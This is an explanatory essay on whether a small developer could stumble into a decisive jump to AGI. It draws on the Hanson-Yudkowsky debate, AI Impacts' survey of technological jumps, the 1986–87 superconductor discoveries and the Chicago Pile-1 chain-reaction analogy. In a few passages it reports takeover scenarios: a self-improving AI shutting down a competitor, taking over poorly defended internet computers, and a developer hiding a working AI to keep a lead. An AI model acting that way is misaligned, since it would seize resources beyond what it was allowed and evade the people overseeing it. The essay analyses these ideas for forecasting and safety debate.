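# The Last-Straw Theory of AGI: Could a Small or Solo Developer Stumble into a Decisive Jump?

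## What the last-straw argument says

The last-straw theory of AGI is the claim that artificial intelligence may be one small piece short of general intelligence, so that whoever adds the piece would suddenly have a system far ahead of every other. The piece might be a change in how a program learns, or a fix for a mistake everyone has been making. Because the piece is small, one person with a modest computing budget might find it, perhaps while looking for something else.

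Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work that people do, though people disagree on exactly where the line lies. Superintelligence is AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The distinction matters here because a system that matched a good engineer would be a valuable product, but it would give its owner power over rivals only if the owner could run a great many copies or if the system soon became much better.

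### Three arguments that people run together

The usual image for the theory, a machine missing its last gear, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used it in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky observed that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in what they achieve. He took this as a light hint that general intelligence is "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added", much as a clock can't keep time without one of its gears, however small. People who repeat the image often omit his caution that evolution cannot literally leave out a gear, because it never builds a machine around an absent part. Programmers can, and nearly finished programs with one wrong number in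 them are common. The argument is also called the "one wrong number problem".

The last-straw argument, also called the "missing gear" argument, is that a small final addition to existing AI could produce a very large jump in ability. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, applied it to small teams in a comment preserved on the wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence*. Dai reasoned that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann must have been built much like a typical professor's, so a comparable gain in AI might take only a few design tweaks, which a small project could find first through luck or slightly greater talent. However, geneticists trace differences in human ability to thousands of gene variants with tiny effects, so von Neumann's advantage may have come from very many tweaks rather than a few.

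The single-insight argument instead assumes that general intelligence rests on one large undiscovered idea, the "secret sauce", which today's AI lacks. The research group AI Impacts examined this idea under the name "one algorithm" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). If intelligence is simple, people might discover it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step would be worth a great deal. AI Impacts answered that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare, so anyone making the argument needs a reason to think intelligence is simpler than other inventions.

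A payoff threshold is a level at which smooth technical progress suddenly makes something useful or possible, with no special final piece required. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which improve gradually until one can reach the next island. For AI, the threshold might be the point at which a system becomes good enough to help with AI research. The economic objection is that developers who see a valuable threshold ahead will spend heavily to reach it early.

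People switch between these arguments, and Yudkowsky's writings contain passages that fit a missing gear and others that fit a secret sauce. The arguments have very different implications for a small developer. If the secret sauce is one deep idea, a lone thinker may find it, and rivals may need time to absorb it. If only a gear is missing, rivals already have everything else, so the discovery is easier to make but also easier to copy. A payoff threshold favours whoever is in front when progress reaches it, which is unlikely to be someone working alone.

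### How a small gain can look like a jump

If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing the task is p^100.

| Reliability per step | Failures per 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 10 | 37% | about 69 steps |
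| 99.9% | 1 | 90% | about 693 steps |

The system goes from useless to dependable as reliability rises by less than five percentage points from the top row to the bottom. The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate when failures are rare. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, makes the same general point that, once accuracy is high, small improvements per step rapidly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

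The table also makes the jump look somewhat less dramatic. Failures fell fifty-fold, which is a substantial engineering improvement, and so the feasible task length rose about fifty-fold. The jump appears only if you track a single task of fixed length. Real work includes tasks of ten steps and of ten thousand, which become feasible at different times, so an employer with a mixture of them would see gradual improvement.

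Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that failing one step doesn't change the chance of failing another. At the opposite extreme, a system either completes a whole job or fails every step, so 95% reliability per step gives a 95% chance of finishing 100 steps, and there is no jump to explain. Real systems lie in between. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when tested on them individually. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which skips some intermediate steps. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects correlation, since a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too.

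Studies of longer tasks lead to a similar correction. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then used those times to estimate the length of task an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) could complete 50% of the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noted that the results fitted fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and the tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap, with the 80% tasks four to six times shorter than the 50% tasks.

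In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on, and Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With the shape Hamilton estimated for AI agents, a fifty-fold gain in feasible length would raise the success rate on a task from 0.6% to about 62%, which is still a large jump but smaller than the rise to 90% under a constant rate. The cause of the flatter curve is unresolved, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates plotted against task length cannot distinguish such a mixture from a failure rate that falls within each task, and that distinguishing them requires repeated runs of the same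 task and some further assumptions.

The ability to correct errors affects a system's chance of finishing a long task more than anything else. Suppose a system makes a mistake on 5% of steps, which gives it a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps. If it learns to notice and repair nine in ten of those mistakes, its effective failure rate drops to 0.5% and its chance of finishing rises to about 61%, even though it makes mistakes just as often. Checking one's work is the kind of modest addition the last-straw argument describes. But a system can also develop this habit gradually. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, they found that newer models adapted to their mistakes markedly better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed.

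### Language models, compute and the labs

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are networks of up to trillions of adjustable numbers. A training program tunes these numbers until the network can predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection. Developers then train the model further, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, and connect it to tools so that it can work as an agent. Steven Byrnes's scenario, in which human-level AI runs on one gaming chip, depends on a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different way of building AI.

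Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs two dollars an hour, a million dollars buys roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, about a ninth of what that model needs. Running a trained model also takes compute, and an owner who wants to run a million copies must pay for all of them.

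Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. It is the small developer's main hope, since a good enough method could let a cheap machine do what now requires an expensive one. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the amount of compute. These help large developers most, and their effect may be too small to notice in a small experiment.

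The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier labs. As of December 2026, their models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. But their ability is uneven. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees ("How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", November 2026). The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion for the quarter ("OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen", November 2026). A small developer here means one person or a handful of people who can spend at most about a million dollars on computing, which is roughly equal to six minutes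 of OpenAI's total costs.

### What a solo developer would need

For one person to make a decisive jump, four conditions have to hold together:

1. A small missing piece exists.
2. Someone can find it with small means.
3. Someone can train and run the resulting system with small means.
4. The finder gains a decisive advantage before others copy the system.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals combined. Someone who gave each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the full claim about a 6% chance. This figure is only an illustration of how much less likely the full claim is than its first premise.

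Even if the missing piece is small, finding it can be expensive. A one-line change may help only in very large models, so that testing it costs as much as a frontier lab's training run. Or it may be one of a great many one-line changes, nearly all of which do nothing, in which case whoever can test the most candidates is most likely to find it. Small developers' one advantage is that there are many of them, and together they try things that a lab's managers would not fund.

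Finding the missing piece can also be cheap even if building the system is expensive. A student might find the piece in a toy model and then discover that it produces AGI only inside a network that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The student could publish the discovery, but only labs that can afford to train such a network could build the AGI.

AGI could also become cheap without anyone finding a missing piece. If hundreds of separate improvements gradually brought its cost down to a million dollars, many people would be able to afford it at about the same time, and no one would have found anything decisive. Estimates of how cheap a mind could be are largely guesswork. In a December 2008 comment, Yudkowsky suspected that an ordinary desktop computer of the time, and perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as formidable as a human one. He called this a rough estimate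 with no real numbers behind it.

The argument is weakest in claiming a decisive advantage, because the features that help a small developer find the missing piece also help everyone else take it. Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. The lead grows when design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks. A last straw would make AI design extremely lumpy, but it would also be a secret short enough to pass on in a conversation. A frontier lab that learned the secret could run the improved system on thousands of times more hardware than the finder owns.

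Yudkowsky's answer is that rapid self-improvement could make even a short lead decisive. In a 2013 passage that *Missing gear for intelligence* reproduces, he imagined a project seven days ahead of its nearest competitor. If the project's AI can improve itself fast enough, those seven days give it a large enough advantage to shut the competitor down. In 2008 he had also suggested that such an AI might overcome a small budget by renting computing power or taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. The last condition therefore assumes that the system could turn a short lead into much more ability or hardware before anyone reacted, and the idea of a missing gear does not establish that.

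"Sudden" progress is a discontinuity, a jump well above the past trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Chess programs made such a jump in 2007, equal to a little over five years of progress, but it did not transform society. "Fast" refers to the rate of change, and even very fast growth can follow its past trend exactly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. In the year it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society, even though its growth rate has not changed.

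"By a small team" specifies only who makes the advance. A frontier lab could cause a sudden jump, and a lone programmer could contribute a useful idea to a steady trend. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) allows that even a takeover of the world could happen without a sudden jump, though it judges this less likely. But a solo developer who starts far behind the labs needs a jump to pass them, because staying on the trend would not close the gap.

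### The debate from 2008 to 2021

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which improves its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use each generation of tools to build the next, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users. If that holds for AI, no single insight would be the last straw. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds that made them, whereas an AI could rewrite the system that does its thinking.

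Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked all parties to state their views as return-on-investment curves, so that historical observations could rule some of them out.

In the most influential reply, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for a continuous acceleration with many contributors rather than a breakthrough within a small group. A short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, gives his two premises, that it is easier to build a "crappier version" of something and that a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact. He concludes that before anyone completes AGI, other people will own nearly complete versions that have already changed the world, and the finisher will gain only a modest edge over them. As a test of his view, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it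 doubles within a single year. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in 2021, in a published exchange with Christiano. He agreed that precursors always exist but denied that they have to matter. He argued that an earlier system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact, and pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. The AI of 2026 supports Christiano on this point, since models that fall short of AGI already earn billions of dollars a quarter. This does not rule out a further jump beyond them, and Christiano himself, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Both men cited past inventions, Christiano chess engines and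 ships, Yudkowsky Bitcoin and the atomic bomb, but examples chosen by the two sides of a debate cannot show how often such jumps occur.

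## How often technologies have jumped: a survey of 38 trends

AI Impacts spent about five years studying how common large jumps are, using records of past technologies, from the height of ancient buildings to the speed of ocean crossings. Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once.

### How AI Impacts measured a jump

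The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each one, they looked for a quantity that people would naturally care about and that had usable records, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day. They set many suggestions aside for lack of data. Grace counts 37 trends in one place and 38 in another, but she bases her percentages on 38.

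AI Impacts measures a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it took. Suppose a technology had been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large.

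This calculation compares each jump with an earlier trend, but old records are often patchy. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke from an established trend, and AI Impacts used "robust" only for jumps that did. Columbus's second voyage counts as a 1,465-year jump in Atlantic crossing speed because it was much faster than his first. AI Impacts attributes the difference to factors such as the crew's experience and ordinary variation between voyages, so it doesn't count the jump as robust.

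### Ten large jumps

| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 | The Egyptian state |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cyrus Field's cable company |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
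| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Field again, with a new company |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | The German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Two airmen in a modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | about 130 | A public port authority |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 | The US government |
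| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 | The Soviet Union |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | Two university groups |

The largest numbers are partly due to slow earlier progress. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, so a pyramid of 62.5 metres was bound to look thousands of years early. The numbers also depend on which curve is fitted to past progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but Grace found that the navy's ships fitted an even steeper curve, which puts it only 11 or 13 years ahead.

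Another 53 events were smaller or less certain jumps. Five were robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and the other 48 broke from trends too unclear for anyone to be confident. In the full results, which AI Impacts (2015) last updated in 2021, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump.

Only the superconductor clearly came from people with few resources. Alcock and Brown flew as a crew of two in 1919, but they relied on an aircraft industry developed during the First World War. Everyone else on the list was backed by a government, an army or a large company.

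The jumps also cluster in quantities that few people were trying to maximise. AI Impacts separated incidental features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well it does its main job. Eleven of the 16 features had a large jump, robust or not, compared with none of the six performance measures. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun's shells reached an altitude of 25 miles because the Germans wanted to frighten a city 75 miles away, and they accepted poor accuracy and a small shell in exchange for range. The general ability of AI systems is much closer to a main performance measure, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps, though six trends are very few to generalise from.

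### From the survey to a prior for AI

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, yet such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Both figures can be true because a jump produces a lot of progress in very little time. For example, if a quantity rises slowly from 0 to 86 over a thousand years and then jumps to 100 within a single year, the jump takes up about 0.1% of the time but accounts for 14% of the progress.

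AGI is a level of ability, and nobody knows when AI will reach it, so the 14% is the starting point for estimating whether AI will get there in the course of a large jump. The 0.1% is an annual rate for estimating whether AI will make such a jump within a given period, and it comes to about 1% over ten years. Grace calculated it by averaging the rates for each trend, so a record of a few decades counts as much as one that spans millennia.

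Both figures are probably too high for a typical technology, because AI Impacts looked for jumps where people already suspected them. It calls its results a loose upper bound at best. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by using a Wikipedia list of technologies, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about 50 technologies from the list and judged that 12 had made a big jump. He assumed that closer study would confirm about a third of these, in line with AI Impacts' 32%, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

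An AI Impacts researcher replied that more than a third of the suspected jumps might be real. The group had studied seven of the 12 technologies in which Sempere suspected a big jump, and confirmed one in three of the seven. Applying that proportion to all 12 would raise his 8% to about 10%. The researcher also noted that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are so broad that they would probably contain a jump somewhere.

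Trends with at least one large robust jump made 38% of their progress in such jumps. If only 8% of technologies ever have one, these jumps account for about 3% of all progress (8% of 38%). A reasonable starting estimate of the probability that AGI will arrive in a large jump is therefore between 3% and 14%. If one such jump in ten comes from people with small means, as in the table, the estimate for a small developer is about 0.3% to 1.4%, without accounting for whether the developer could keep the lead. The one-in-ten figure is based on only ten events, so the true proportion could easily be a third or a fiftieth.

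However, a century of past progress is a poor threshold for a field as fast as AI. If a quantity doubles every year, a jump of ten years multiplies it by about a thousand, and a jump of a hundred years by about 10³⁰. A commenter on Sempere's essay imagined a secret US project costing a trillion dollars, at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The project would have put AI just under four years ahead of its trend in computing, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate jump. A lead of three or four years could well be decisive, so the rarity of century-sized jumps is weaker evidence against the last-straw theory than it first appears.

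The survey also leaves out increases from zero, such as the first roller coaster, which are infinite in proportional terms. If AGI is similarly new, a record of steady trends may be the wrong comparison. AI Impacts answers that an important new technology would also cause a jump in some broader quantity that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This argument is persuasive for most inventions, but it depends on someone having tracked the right quantity.

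The survey's only direct evidence about AI comes from two trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the AlexNet network won in 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years or more, but the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier results for comparison. A ten-year jump would be extraordinary in such a fast-moving field, so its absence from two trends tells us little.

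Sempere raised his own estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point, with perhaps a 2% chance per year if one happens at all. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. Several readers disagreed, because its gains came from more spending and followed a curve that researchers had already plotted.

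### The 1919 flight and the threshold of range

Passenger liners had been getting faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in June 1919. The flight took around 16 hours at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The liners' record had risen from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, liners would have needed some 361 years to gain another 80 knots. Ten years had passed since the last record, so AI Impacts counts the flight as 351 years early. If you assume instead that liner speeds grew by about 1.3% a year, the flight was only about 100 years early.

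Aeroplanes themselves made no such leap in 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the best liner averaged in 1909, so even if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have beaten the ships' trend by only about six years. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft then improved in both speed and range for sixteen years. The extra speed could affect the Atlantic record only once aircraft had enough range to cross, so sixteen years of speed gains entered the record at once.

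This was a payoff threshold, and it gave nobody a commanding lead. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize, several crews were preparing to compete for it, and another aircraft had crossed in stages a few weeks earlier. If Alcock and Brown had failed, someone else would probably have succeeded soon after.

Passengers also waited a long time for the benefit. Flying boats carried a few rich travellers between the wars, but Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass travel from 1945, when the first landplane service crossed with 12 passengers. By 1950 airlines were carrying 312,000 people a year across the Atlantic. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, shipping companies began to abandon their liner services in the 1950s, more than thirty years after the record fell. Besides speed, an airline needs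 safety, comfort and a price that people will pay.

Anyone tracking aircraft range could have predicted the 1919 jump. Grace makes the same point about the 1957 missile. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft to have made the crossing had averaged 288 knots. Once rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, an enormous jump in the speed record was inevitable.

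### Why a visible threshold rarely brings a windfall

The economic objection to payoff thresholds is that developers spend heavily to reach them early. AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary gun. If ordinary guns fired bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun firing at just over 500 were a hundred times as useful, manufacturers would put more and more effort into the faster gun, up to the point where it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce as an ordinary one. When it went on sale, bullet speed would jump, but the value buyers got for each dollar would barely change.

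A new technology usually starts out too expensive to be worth having and gradually gets cheaper. If many firms are trying to build it, one will succeed at about the time it becomes barely worth the price. The benefit then grows gradually from almost nothing, even though the technical measure has jumped. Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but didn't clearly make destruction cheaper. AI Impacts presents this argument as theory and doesn't know how well history supports it.

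Investors held back from the transatlantic telegraph even though its value was obvious, because they doubted that Field could make it work. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took more than a week, and New York celebrated with a parade. After the cable failed, the public lost confidence, and Field couldn't raise the money for another attempt until 1864. The second cable opened in 1866, and Grace suspects that Field's persistence brought fast communication across the ocean forward by years.

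In the gun example, the full cost also applies to every gun. Software is different, because a developer pays for the research once and can then copy the program cheaply. Users could therefore see a sudden gain in value even if the developer had spent nearly as much as it stood to earn. A model that is expensive to run because it needs a lot of computing would be more like the gun.

The argument fails completely when nobody knows that a threshold is within reach. If one discovery takes a technology from impossible to cheap, the technology is never barely worth the price, and competition among firms has not already eroded the gain. This matters for the last-straw theory because the frontier labs already spend billions of dollars on the routes to AGI they can see, so a small developer would need a route the labs had overlooked or dismissed.

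### Superconductors: a prize that physicists thought impossible

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For the first one, discovered in 1911, the limit was 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C. By 1973 the record had slowly risen to 23 K, where it stayed. A superconductor that worked above 77 K would have been far more practical, because liquid nitrogen could have cooled it instead of expensive liquid helium, but most physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything much above 30 K.

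In 1983 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, began testing metal oxides, which specialists regarded as a dead end. *April 1986* (Garisto, 2023) describes how their nickel compounds disappointed them and they switched to copper. In early 1986 a compound of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen became superconducting at 35 K. A French group had made the same material earlier but had cooled it only to 77 K, so they never saw it superconduct.

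The paper came out in June 1986, and nobody cited it for the rest of the year. Physicists had seen too many false alarms to pay much attention. Meanwhile, Bednorz and Müller collected better evidence and raised the transition temperature to nearly 40 K by replacing lanthanum with strontium. A Tokyo group confirmed their result in late November, and Rowell (1991), in *High‐Temperature Superconductivity*, recalls the group's announcement in Boston that December as the start of a frantic year.

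IBM's researchers lost the record within two months of that announcement. At the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), Maw-Kuen Wu and two graduate students had been studying metal alloys for NASA, which agreed to let them change subject. By UAH's account, they took six weeks. At the end of January 1987, working with Paul Chu's group in Houston, they found that a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, now known as YBCO, was superconducting at 93 K. Riordon, in *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, calls the partnership a long shot in a field that large laboratories dominated, and says the partners' equipment was poorly suited to such high temperatures. They were also lucky. Chu had found that pressure raised the temperature limit for superconductivity, and his team chose yttrium because its smaller atoms should have a similar effect. Physics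 Today's *Bell Labs Wins Long-Running Patent Battle over High-Tc Superconductor* (2000) reports that this reasoning later proved wrong.

Rivals reproduced YBCO far more quickly than they had the Zurich compound. Paul Grant, at IBM's laboratory in California, saw the first data and expected the messy mixture to be hard to reproduce, but he and others did so within 48 hours. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the discovery, hundreds of laboratories joined in, and groups in the United States, China, Japan and Europe all passed 90 K in the first months of 1987. The recipe involved grinding three powders together and baking them, which anyone with a pottery kiln could do. By 1988 schools could buy a demonstration kit for $25.

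The climb from 35 K to 93 K equalled 140 years of progress at the old rate of 0.41 K a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) found that progress then continued at 5.7 K a year, because the discovery had opened a family of materials to everyone. Grace found a similar pattern across the survey. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick count. This pattern is bad for a small developer, because a jump that opens up a new field also gives larger rivals many further improvements to find. Progress in superconductors later slowed, however. The record at normal pressure had passed 130 K by 1993, and Chu's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS* (2026) gives it as 151 K, a rise of only about 20 K in 33 years.

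The discoverers gained fame but very little control. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize only nineteen months after submitting their paper. Four organisations fought over the US patent on YBCO for a dozen years. Bell Labs won, though it had neither started the field nor made the compound first. By their own account, its scientists had identified the exact superconducting ingredient just over a week before anyone else. Members of Chu's laboratory were still disputing the origins of two other patents more than twenty years later, in *Hor v. Chu*. The patents were also worth less than people had hoped. Garisto judged in 2023 that these materials had proved unsuitable for commercial use and mainly interested scientists.

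The superconductors meet three of the four conditions for a decisive jump by a small developer. The missing piece was small, a few people could find it, and the product was cheap to make. They fail the fourth because the recipe needed only a modest laboratory, so every other laboratory could use it too. The best evidence for the last-straw theory is the five months after June 1986, when the paper was in print and almost everyone ignored it. Bednorz and Müller could do little with that time except run more experiments. If Yudkowsky is right about self-improvement, the developer of an AI might do a great deal in five months, as long as rivals were equally slow to believe the result. Rivals would find it harder to keep doubting a working AI, because anyone who used it could see its abilities, but a developer who wanted to keep the lead could decline to show it.

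## The nuclear chain reaction

A developer whose AI could improve itself might do far more with a five-month lead than Bednorz and Müller did. The usual analogy for how such improvement could suddenly start is a nuclear chain reaction. Adding one more layer to a pile of uranium and graphite that does almost nothing can make its radiation keep doubling.

### What k measures

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these go on to split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, and a pile at k = 1 is called "critical".

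A pile below the threshold still multiplies any neutrons that appear in it. One starting neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation and k² in the one after, so the average total is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

| k | Total neutrons from one | Generations until 90% of them have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 2,301 |

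The step from 0.99 to 0.999 raises k by less than 1% but multiplies the total by ten.

The first reactor ran at a k of about 1.0006. Each generation of neutrons was 0.06% larger than the one before, so their number doubled roughly every 1,155 generations (ln(2)/ln(1.0006)). Each doubling took two minutes, so an average generation lasted about a tenth of a second.

Fission releases most neutrons almost instantly, but a small share emerge seconds later, as the fragments of split atoms decay. These late neutrons slow the reaction enough for a person to control it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the safety margin at about 0.65%. Beyond that, the reaction can sustain itself without the late neutrons, and it can grow faster than anyone can push a control rod back in.

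### From an idea in 1933 to a bomb in 1945

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. He realised that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep a reaction going, but he didn't know of one that did. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Szilard had one deep idea almost to himself, as in the single-insight argument, but he couldn't put it to use for five years.

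In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons split uranium. Other laboratories confirmed the result within weeks. Szilard asked his colleagues to keep further findings quiet, but in the spring of 1939 a group in Paris published its measurements of the neutrons that fission releases.

By then the missing piece was public, and most of the remaining work was industrial. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. It contained 330 tonnes of graphite, 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide and 4.9 tonnes of uranium metal, and it went critical on 2 December 1942. The first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States dropped two more on Japan that August.

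### How Fermi found the threshold before he crossed it

Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. His team could check this as they built, because the neutron count shows how close a pile is to k = 1 while it is still below it. Uranium gives off a few stray neutrons on its own and the pile multiplies them, so a neutron counter settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). The reciprocal of that reading is therefore proportional to 1 − k. As the reading shoots up from 10 to 100 to 1,000, its reciprocal falls towards zero, from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, and anyone can plot the reciprocal and extend the line to see which layer will bring it to zero.

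In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky retold the story of the final experiment. With layer 57 in place and the control rods holding the reaction down, Fermi ordered the last rod out in stages. The first time, he pointed to the spot on the graph where the pen would level off, and a few minutes later it stopped there. That delay fits, since 2,301 generations of a tenth of a second take about four minutes. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace would keep climbing. The radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, and the pile was still producing only about half a watt when he shut it down.

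### Yudkowsky's analogy

Yudkowsky told this story to Hanson to show that a regular cycle can still produce an abrupt change. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have missed the difference between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006. He then asked what an AI's "average neutron multiplication factor" would be. If each improvement an AI made to itself led on average to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress would sustain itself, and a small change could push the system past that threshold.

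He called the analogy inexact. One fission is much like another, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be a new invention, so an AI's k could change at every step and might fall as the easy ideas run out.

Readers who commented on the post raised a different objection, that Fermi could use a model to work out which layer mattered, while Yudkowsky had no such model of AI. One thought Hanson, with his economic data, was closer to Fermi's position. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* accepts that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood neutrons, and treats this as the danger, because developers might cross a threshold without knowing where it was. This possibility is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the threshold exists or is close.

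### Estimates of k for AI research

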